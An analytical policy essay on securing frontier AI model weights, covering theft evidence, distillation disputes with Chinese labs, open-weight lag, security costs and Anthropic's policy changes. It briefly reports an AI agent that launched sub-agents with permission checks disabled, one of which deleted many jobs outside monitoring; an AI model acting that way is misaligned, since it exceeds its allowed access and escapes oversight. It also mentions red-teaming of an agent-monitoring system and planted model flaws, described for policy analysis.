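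Successful break-ins are easier to interpret than failed ones. Hacktron proved that OpenAI had a serious flaw. If its researchers had spent 72 hours and found nothing, they would have shown very little about what a state could do in a year.

The most informative check would be by outsiders with inside access. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has done this for other parts of Anthropic's safety work. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on confidential material but was published, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. Neither exercise was about protecting weights, but they show that a company can let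 critics in, keep the details secret and still allow them to publish an unfavorable verdict.

Something similar should be possible for theft. RAND's SL3 already calls for test attacks by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. A company that claims SL3 ought to have commissioned such a test and could let the testers publish the overall result. Publishing it would answer Anthropic's complaint about RAND far better than another denial.

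This works less well for the higher levels. Private testers may not know the methods that the best intelligence services use, and a government agency that knows them will be reluctant to explain why a company failed, because the explanation could reveal those methods. The public might get only a pass or a fail, from an agency with its own reasons to reassure or alarm people. Even so, a government verdict would add something that no private assessment can currently offer.

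### What the lack of known thefts proves

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public theft of a model as of December 2025. The accounts of the July hearing and the December assessments describe theft only as a danger.

How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Let p be the probability that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, as somebody might judge it before looking at the public record. Let d be the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls to:

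p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 30%. If the public would hear of four thefts in five, so that d is 80%, silence cuts the probability to about 8%. If d is only 10%, the probability stays at about 28%. These starting figures are invented, and nobody has good ones, but whatever p is, silence is only weak evidence against a theft if thefts usually stay secret.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never been made public. Most intrusions by the groups behind such attacks go undiscovered for years. Model weights are large files, so their theft is easier to notice than the theft of a document, but monitoring doesn't always cover everything. In one incident from Anthropic's August report, an employee set an AI agent to work on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources, outside the company's monitoring.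 The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, a sign that a thief copying a file would not leave. It thinks the deletion was a mistake but, as rud.is points out, has no record to confirm this.

A hacker took employees' discussions from OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, but most people learned of it only the following year, when the New York Times reported it. According to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI's Internal AI Discussions*, which relays that report, the hacker did not reach the company's core code. Companies have become more open since then, at least about small incidents. OpenAI itself announced the 2026 theft of login details, and Anthropic now publishes lists of its own failures. It is hard to say whether either company would announce the theft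 of its best model as quickly, particularly if a government asked it to keep quiet.

A theft by criminals or activists is probably much more likely to become public than one by a state, because criminals tend to sell what they steal or demand a ransom for it, and activists publish it. The lack of known thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that no large criminal market in frontier weights exists. It is poor evidence about theft by foreign intelligence services, and the low ratings in December are a better guide to that risk.

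Outsiders may not be able to detect a theft from its effects. If a Chinese company suddenly released a model that closely resembled an unreleased American one, the company could have built it through distillation or its own research. An intelligence agency could also use a stolen model for years without releasing anything.

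## Whether guarding models keeps capabilities from spreading

Guarding a model's weights delays the spread of its abilities, probably by months, but does not stop it. A rival without the weights can still learn the methods used to build the model, train another model on its outputs, or wait for someone to publish an equally good one. Criminal gangs can run a stolen or downloaded model, but very few could build one. States and large companies can do both, so guarding weights probably holds back criminals for longer than it holds back China.

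### Know-how

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., July 2026) lists 44 ways to obtain an AI company's methods without permission. Most come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. Six are new and apply mainly to ideas. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing a researcher into saying too much, and learning secrets from former employees.

The twenty experts who helped with the study thought several of the methods were feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about human sources. Even a loyal engineer might explain too much at a conference, and software on the company's network would not detect it.

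The limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model by 23 days would not protect an idea. A page of notes describing a new training method takes up perhaps three kilobytes and could be sent in three thousandths of a second.

Complicated ideas are easier to defend, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend. Competitors can also work out some ideas by using the product. Once customers had tried a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, other developers knew that the approach worked.

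The study proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A company first protects the weights to a suitable level and then adds measures for its ideas:

- ISL1: a few ordinary precautions, such as software that watches important computers for intruders
- ISL2: sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and training staff to be discreet
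- ISL3: formal compartments with lists of authorised people, labels on sensitive documents, and monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour
- ISL4: encryption that separates the compartments, rooms shielded against radio signals, strict travel rules, and planted false information to identify leakers
- ISL5: isolated buildings, security clearances, nobody working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and living quarters on site

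Compartments matter most in this scheme, because a spy who gets into one learns only part of the recipe. But they don't suit AI research well, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels. On the higher levels, those from intelligence agencies tended to think shielded rooms were essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

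Even perfect secrecy would not keep an idea exclusive forever, because someone else may think of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they don't estimate how much any particular theft would matter. They mention DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing power, and credit this at least partly to better methods, including distillation. DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million makes the achievement look greater than it was, because it covers only the final training run. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

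### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a competitor's model can do it in four steps:

1. Write a large number of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. Send them to the competitor's model, the teacher, and save its answers, along with its reasoning if it shows any.
3. Discard the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train its own model, the student, to give the remaining answers when it gets the same tasks.

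The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. The student generates several answers to a problem, the teacher scores them, and further training makes the student more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well.

In textbook distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to each possible next word. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns 90% to one word and 8% to another. The student can learn much more from these probabilities than from the chosen word alone, but a developer distilling a competitor's model can usually get only the words.

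Distillation copies much less than theft does. The student model learns only from the teacher model's answers to the prompts chosen for training. If the teacher refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the student can't learn the method from those refusals. Stolen weights contain whatever the model has learned, and the thief can remove the refusals. Distillation is therefore a less direct route to the most dangerous knowledge. General skills do carry over, however, and a student that has learned to write excellent code will probably be better at hacking too.

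### The accusations against Chinese companies

Complaints about distillation go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

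Anthropic gave far more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It identified the companies from internet addresses and other records of the requests, and said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

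The last detail is quite persuasive, since ordinary customers rarely switch so much of their work in a day. But nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can check the records, and Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, used the post to defend them. The numbers also vary more than the word "industrial-scale" suggests. At a thousand words each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million words. That might be plenty to teach a model a particular skill, but it is tiny next to the trillions of words developers use to train a large model from scratch.

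The US government made its fullest accusation on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies said six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

| Company | American models it allegedly used | What it allegedly built or improved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | R1 and V3 |
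| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o, among many others | Kimi K3 and Kimi K2 |
| Alibaba | Versions of Claude, and GPT-5 | The Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Versions of Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Opus | Its own AI models |

The advisory names models, skills and approximate dates, but its account of the companies includes no records that readers could use to check them. Some entries are odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later update, but then the dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems suggest that readers shouldn't rely heavily on individual entries, but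 they don't show that the main accusation is false, and the agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms the "core" of these companies' strategy. Independent researchers doubt this, particularly for Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. A few days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, replied that Fable had been public only since 1 July and that nobody could collect the data, train a model and release it in two weeks, SiliconANGLE reported. Hancock's timing is a little too strict, because Anthropic's customers had been using Fable before 12 June, when export controls led the company to switch it off, and a developer can add distilled examples late in training.

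Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, made a better objection, which is that if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its answers, and nobody has. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by getting feedback on its own attempts. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* also quotes specialists who found real innovations in K3's design. Moonshot's earlier K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, which suggests that its training data included Claude's answers, but those could have come from the internet, where people post them widely. Distillation most likely saved the Chinese companies some time and money, but they could probably have built strong models without it.

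### Theft, or a broken contract?

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the advisory, but China's foreign ministry called the accusations "unfounded" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). In July, China's Ministry of Commerce had said that the United States had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

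The ministry argues, awkwardly, both that the accusation is baseless and that everyone does it. Still, its point about American companies has some support. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model. But Thinking Machines had permission, because Moonshot publishes K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

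That makes distillation look partly like a contract dispute. The Chinese companies allegedly paid for answers and then used them in ways the seller had forbidden. They did not take the weights or any secret document, and a company would struggle to claim copyright in its model's answers because American copyright law protects works by human authors. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, nevertheless called it "IP theft and industrial espionage". Many people found Anthropic's objection ironic because it had trained its own models on huge amounts of copyrighted text. Using thousands of false accounts is more serious than just breaking the terms of service, and "fraud" seems a fair word for it if the accusations are true, but it is still a much smaller intrusion than copying the model itself.

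### How far behind are open-weight models?

A developer can avoid spying or distillation by waiting for an open-weight model. Researchers usually estimate the wait by measuring the time between a closed model first reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. The Singapore Consensus of 2026 put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the task, and Mahmood put the average at three months. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had earlier estimated, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that the best open-weight models performed about 15% worse than closed ones. That figure is hard to convert into months, because closing a 15% gap may take a few weeks on one test and a year on another.

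Kimi K3 is evidence for the lower end of these ranges. Moonshot launched it about two weeks after Anthropic restored access to Fable, and it matched leading closed models on several tests. However, comparing release dates understates the gap, because Anthropic had trained Fable before selling it and by July may have had a better model in-house. A model can also match the leading model at coding while lagging well behind at tasks that the usual tests don't cover.

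K3 also shows that the United States has little control over this route. When Moonshot launched it, experts called it the most advanced open-weight model so far. A decision in Beijing therefore largely determined how soon a criminal could download a model as capable as Fable, and Anthropic's server security made only a slight difference.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel stress in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody can recall a published model, but governments can still limit what people do with it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint, because a downloaded model needs hardware to run, and an army or company that wants to run many thousands of copies needs a great deal of it. Anthropic adds that large-scale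 distillation also requires advanced chips. Governments could also restrict the next model before its developer publishes it.

Chip controls do much less to stop a small group that wants to run one copy of a model, since it can probably rent enough computing power without attracting attention. Controls on publishing American models have the same weakness. Just Security warns that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access but do little to prevent misuse inside the United States.

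According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the Trump administration seemed certain in July 2026 to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. The aim was to protect investment in American models. China was apparently considering its own export limits, which would cover open-weight models. The Chinese limits could easily do more than an American listing to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, because they might stop the next model like K3 from appearing online. An American listing could make it harder for Moonshot to train a successor, but would leave every existing copy of its models in use.

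### Protecting property and preventing harm

The Entity List plan mixes up two aims. Protecting intellectual property is about who profits from a model and who leads, while preventing harm is about who can do damage with it and which safeguards they would have to get past. If Moonshot had bought a licence to train K3 on Fable's answers, Anthropic would have no complaint about its property, but K3 would be just as dangerous.

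Guarding an unreleased model that is very good at hacking serves both aims. If it were stolen, the developer would lose its lead and the thief would gain a powerful weapon, possibly one not yet fully trained to refuse harmful requests. Good security helps prevent both outcomes, whichever one the company meant to prevent.

Copying a capability that is not especially dangerous can hurt a developer's business without putting the public at risk. A student model that has learned to write neat spreadsheets takes sales from the teacher's developer. The lost sales could be large, since Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of K3's output when Fortune compared prices, and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable's. But nobody else is worse off, and the customers save money. Conversely, a company that publishes a model with expert knowledge of viruses may put many people at risk without infringing anyone's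 property rights.

American officials and companies often talk about both in terms of harm. Anthropic warned that distilled models probably lack safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks. This is a real danger, though the student's developer can add safeguards and the teacher's refusals limit what the student learns. Kratsios' complaint in April that distillation could strip away guardrails had very little to do with weapons. He meant guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

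Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Such a rule would treat dangerous American and Chinese models alike, even if one had been copied from the other.

The conflict is sharpest over safety research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RAND's example of a valuable secret, makes a model more useful and better at doing what people want. If the company that invented it had cared only about its lead, it would have kept the technique secret for as long as possible, but a company that cared about preventing harm would have wanted every developer to use it, because a rival's badly behaved model can hurt people too. Its inventors published it in 2017. A developer that finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their users will face the same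 choice, with much more money at stake.

Defences against distillation can also hinder safety work. A model's written reasoning is useful for training a student model, so developers have a commercial reason to hide it from customers, but this also stops outside researchers from checking it for signs of deception. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If a company suspects the wrong person, an honest customer may unknowingly get a slightly worse answer, and an independent tester may publish results that don't describe the model other customers use. Companies could avoid some of these problems by registering trusted researchers and giving them unaltered access.

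Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that export rules meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be making them more likely. This could happen when people test whether a model can help to make a virus. Testers have to discuss sensitive biology, and a rule against sharing that knowledge with foreigners may exclude some of the people best able to design the test.

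### What a delay is good for

The time that security buys depends on the quickest route still open to the rival. Count in months from the day a developer finishes a model. Let t be the time at which a rival could steal the weights, k the time it would need to build an equally good model using its own or stolen methods, d the time it would need with distillation, and o the wait for an open-weight model. Preventing the theft then delays the rival by:

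min(k, d, o) − t

Suppose a company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and foreign spies could steal it as soon as it is finished. The best company in the spies' country could build its own equivalent by June. It could also distil the original, but only once the model is on sale, so distillation would run from April to July. An equally good open-weight model appears in August. Guarding the weights therefore delays the foreign country by five months, from January to June. It delays a criminal gang, which can only wait for the open-weight model, by seven. Stopping distillation as well would change neither delay, because the foreign country can build its own model sooner and the gang wouldn't train one.

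These dates are invented, but the example shows why protecting a model matters most before its release. If the spies could not have taken the weights until May, guarding them would delay their country by only one month. In this case, keeping methods secret also deserves more attention than preventing distillation, because the country's own research is its quickest route.

A delay of five or seven months can be very valuable for fixing software. If defenders used the new model to find flaws and repaired a fifth of the remaining ones each month, about a third would be left after five months and a fifth after seven. But much of the delay is wasted if defenders can't use the model either, so the security experts who objected to the restrictions on Anthropic's newest models had a point.

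The case is weaker for biological weapons. A government might need years to make every DNA supplier screen its orders, and a virus designed seven months later is just as deadly. A delay would still help if officials used it to finish work already under way. In research on loss of control, too, extra months reduce the danger only if the leading developer spends them on testing.

How much a five-month lead helps a country stay ahead depends on how fast AI is improving. Most armed forces take longer than that to adopt a new tool. A recent essay in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access to the best models keeps the United States ahead. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, a five-month lead would be worth about four years of progress at the ordinary pace. People who expect such a speed-up soon have good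 reason to want strong security for internal models, even if it requires large sacrifices. For everyone else, five months is a modest gain, and a developer would lose all of it if the security measures set its own research back five months.

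## What stronger security costs, and who should pay

Strong security probably slows AI research, makes hiring harder and costs a lot of money. The published figures are rough estimates, and nobody seems to have measured the slowdown, so it is hard to tell whether protecting a lead of a few months is worth the delay.

### Time, staff and money

Most protections take up a little of researchers' time. In October 2024 Anthropic described the controls it planned for its more dangerous models, and the list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Employees who needed access to the weights would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. Someone else would also have to review their changes to important code.

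If checks like these took 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, which is a guess, researchers would lose about 4% of their working time. The real loss could be much larger if researchers gave up on experiments that needed approval, or close to zero if the company built good tools for working without direct access to the weights, as Anthropic planned to do.

In a February post about rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no figures. The safeguards can't have slowed the company drastically, because it went on to release some of the world's most capable models. But Anthropic did not design them to stop a state that targets the company, so its experience is weak evidence about the cost of SL4 or SL5.

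Stronger security also requires staff. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, which would be 100 to 200 people at a company of 2,000. Any large software company needs some of those people anyway, so only the rest are an extra cost.

Vetting could reduce the supply of researchers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants government agencies to help screen AI staff with access to sensitive systems. It accepts that this may require changes to employment law, and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear power, as a precedent. Gekker and colleagues combined the opinions of 14 workshop participants and seven other experts to rank ways of improving AI security by cost-effectiveness. "Cost" here meant effort and difficulty more than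 money, and government-backed background checks came tenth.

Nobody knows how many researchers would fail such checks or leave to avoid them. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that very strong security would drive out Chinese nationals. Losing them could harm security as well as research, because researchers who leave for Chinese companies take a lot of know-how with them.

The largest published estimate is from IFP, which says that full-scale data centres at SL5 would require "tens of billions in funding". A bill of $30 billion would be less than a tenth of what four American companies expected to invest in AI during 2025. Because the data centres would also do useful work, only part of the total is the extra cost of security, and IFP does not say how much.

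Some measures are much cheaper. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked an online library of security guidance first for cost-effectiveness. They ranked tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth for importance, but it missed the top ten for cost-effectiveness. The library is worth having, but it will not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model.

### Less scrutiny

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to check a company's safety claims. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to show its complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

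Two hundred readers are still a lot, and the change makes sense if the aim is to stop leaks. But Anthropic also relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out something important, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full version. The lost time is only a forecast, while this drawback already follows from Anthropic's written rules, though nobody can say how many objections it will prevent.

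Outside reviewers can make up for some of the loss. Under the policy, experts with no financial interest in Anthropic read the report with almost nothing removed and publish their criticisms, including whether the company hid too much from the public. Anthropic must arrange this only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also ask for a review. Extending these reviews to every report would take some money and staff time, but it would let the company keep sensitive information secret without asking the public to take its word for what it left out.

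### How Anthropic changed its promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models by danger into AI Safety Levels and set protections for each. ASL-3, the third level, covers models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and differs from RAND's SL3. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind such policies, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make companies work urgently on protections. A company that has promised not to train a dangerous model without them has a strong reason to get them ready.

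| Version | Whom the company promised to keep from stealing weights | What it promised if it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | For ASL-3 models, attackers without a state's backing; states should succeed only at significant expense | Pause training |
| May 2025 | For ASL-3 models, most attackers, but not states that target the company or insiders who can get access to the weights; for models that dramatically speed up AI progress, states too | Restrict release and further training |
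| July 2026 | Protections at least as strong as those already in place for ASL-3; security against states becomes a recommendation to the whole industry | Delay in certain cases, which depend on what competitors do |

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments and making its reasons public as far as possible.

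The company narrowed its promise about insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad because the change made the standard easier to meet.

Anthropic did not blame competition for that change. It argued that the main danger from biological weapons would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the model's safeguards was more likely to lead to this than theft. That may be true of a thief who keeps the model private, but the argument doesn't work well for an employee who leaks the weights online on principle, because the leak would give everyone an unguarded model.

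Anthropic cited competition as a reason for the much larger change it made in February 2026. The May 2025 version would have required protection against theft by states for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic instead recommends that every developer of such a model have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and says it cannot commit to this alone. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, gives the same account of the company's reasoning.

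Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies to act. It also complained that governments had moved slowly on safety and now prioritized competitiveness. It pointed out that RAND itself considered SL5 impossible at the time.

The risk of falling behind competitors is a stronger argument against pausing training than against improving security. A company that stops training certainly falls behind for as long as it stops. Spending heavily on protecting model weights may also set a company back, but it makes the company less likely to lose its lead through theft. Whether the company gains or loses overall depends on the size of these two effects, and Anthropic did not publish any figures.

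The new policy also brings back much of the reasoning that the company rejected in 2023. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models would impose similar risks anyway. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' models and protections, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

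Three of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and nobody else is close, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risks, but only while it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. If one competitor finds a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but might not delay.

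None of these covers a close competitor with weak protections, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. It is still working on stronger security, though. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), by April it had chosen and begun two ambitious research projects to find unusual ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. If the projects succeed, security against states may become cheap enough for one company to adopt alone.

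### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, but IFP thinks their promises to protect models from theft are weak. According to IFP, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. That level is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. IFP found no specific security commitments from OpenAI, whose policy is called the Preparedness Framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

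IFP blames competition for poor security across the industry, but it doesn't quote either company as giving that reason. Its assessment also predates the latest security reviews, and companies often revise their security policies.

Written promises are a poor guide to actual security. The December 2026 reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same level, although Anthropic had promised far more in writing. A company may have decent protections even if its commitments are vague, and making detailed commitments may not be enough to produce such protections.

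### The cost of going first

A company that strengthens its security alone pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. The work slows it down, which lets competitors catch up, and the benefit to the country depends on whether those competitors improve their security too. Suppose three American companies have models of similar ability, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights to a foreign state in a given year. The state needs to steal only one model. If the thefts are independent, the chance that it gets at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

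If one company cuts its own chance to 10%, the overall national risk falls by only ten percentage points, to 56%, and competitors gain on the company because it has slowed its own research. If all three companies do so together, the risk falls to 27%, and none of them gains on the others because all have slowed down.

These percentages are invented, but the problem is real. It explains why a company can sincerely want strict security for everyone and still not adopt it. A company that does not want to spend the money can also use the same explanation as an excuse.

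### A worked example

People who apply the competitiveness test, which requires a measure to preserve a lead, can use a few figures to work out whether stronger security passes. The figures below are illustrative.

A company is 8 months ahead of a foreign rival. If the rival steals its best model, the lead falls to 1 month. The yearly chance of theft is 30%, and better security would cut it to 10%. But the security would also slow the company's research by 10%, which costs it 1.2 months over the year. Let L be the lead, S the lead after a theft, p and q the chances of theft without and with the security, and c the months lost. The expected lead without the security is:

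(1 − p)L + pS = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 months

With the security it is:

(1 − q)(L − c) + qS = 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.22 months

The security is barely worth having, since it adds about ten days to the expected lead. The company would do better without it if the original chance of theft were below about 25% and security still cut it to 10%, or if the original chance were 30% but security slowed research by more than about 13%.

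Small changes in the figures can therefore reverse the answer, and the two most important figures, the chance of theft and the slowdown, are unknown. The companies could at least measure the slowdown by introducing a new restriction in some research teams a few months before others and comparing how much work the teams finish. This would be better than guessing, though it would not settle how an entire company performs under SL4.

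### Harm to other people

Measuring security only by its effect on a company's lead ignores the harm a thief could do to other people. Suppose the chance of theft without the security measure is 20% and the other figures stay the same. The company's expected lead is then 6.6 months without the measure and 6.22 months with it. The measure shortens the lead by about 12 days, so competitiveness alone would not justify it.

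If a stolen model would do $10 billion of damage to hospitals, power companies and their customers, cutting the annual chance of theft from 20% to 10% would prevent an average of $1 billion of damage a year. A government that cares about the victims should approve the measure unless 12 days of lead are worth more than $1 billion to the country. They might be if the country is about to develop a decisive weapon, but in most years they seem to be worth less.

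The damage estimate should include only harm that the security prevents, so it should leave out attacks that criminals could soon carry out with a downloaded model instead of a stolen one. Counting the effects on everyone does not always favour more security, because slower research can also hurt outsiders, such as patients who have to wait longer for a drug that a better model would have helped to find.

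Some of the harm from weak security may not appear for years. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that secretly plants a flaw in an American model and saves it for a war. The flaw would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to pay for protection against it.

### A public programme to reach SL5

IFP wants the government to pay for much of the protection that companies can't justify commercially. Its proposal comes from people who helped create RAND's scale, and it sets out a national effort over two to three years, under the White House. The work falls into five areas:

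- software, including tools that rewrite insecure code and mathematical proofs that programs behave as intended
- hardware, including government technology that makes equipment hard to tamper with, and a map of the suppliers on whom AI companies depend
- staff, including background checks, tighter control of access to weights, and protection for employees whom foreign agents threaten
- buildings, including extremely secure data centres
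- support, including intelligence about foreign attackers and test attacks every three months by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA

The data centres would come in stages. Officials would first study whether existing sites could meet SL5. They would then build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large ones from scratch. Full-scale sites would follow, and the government would own and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does with some national laboratories.

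IFP mainly wants the tools to be ready, without requiring companies to use them immediately. It argues that if the country suddenly needed to protect its models from capable states, developing the ability to do so would take years. Developing the tools now would not in itself slow AI research, and the government could decide later whether to require them, subsidise them or leave the choice to companies.

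This answers the competitiveness objection well, because most of the delay would come only if somebody decided that the danger justified it. But a company under competitive pressure may leave the tools unused, and officials may wait too long to insist on them. IFP also suggests moving a model to the pilot sites in an emergency, if its developer discovers after training that it is dangerous. But by then a foreign state may already have a copy, particularly if it had spies in the company during training.

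The proposal would also benefit private companies at public expense, since they own the weights. Government ownership of the buildings partly addresses this, because companies could pay rent as they would for any other data centre, and taxpayers would cover only the extra cost of security against foreign states.

### Help from investigators

The government already gives companies some help against spies. In November 2026, allegations of spying involving Nvidia, the chip designer, drew attention to this help. In *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complained that the help was often one-sided.

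The allegations don't prove espionage, and complaints from a few executives don't establish how well the system works. But companies have less reason to cooperate if they share information about their staff and incidents and learn little in return. IFP proposes faster security clearances for important staff, so that agencies can show them classified intelligence. That would be much cheaper than building a data centre, and it would help companies decide which expensive protections they need.

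### Making companies pay

A binding rule could make all American developers improve their security at once. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, the former security adviser who favours compulsion, also sees a mismatch between AI companies' statements about the dangers of their models and their spending on cybersecurity. The criticism is fair, because a company that warns of catastrophe should expect people to ask why it has not finished putting in place the protections it could buy.

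Anthropic supports something similar in principle. Its policy says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have independent bodies decide which developers must prove their systems are safe, and whether their proof is good enough. The company also wants countries to coordinate their standards and spare small developers unnecessary work. This position follows from its claim that it can't act alone, though supporting such oversight in principle is easier than accepting it in a particular bill.

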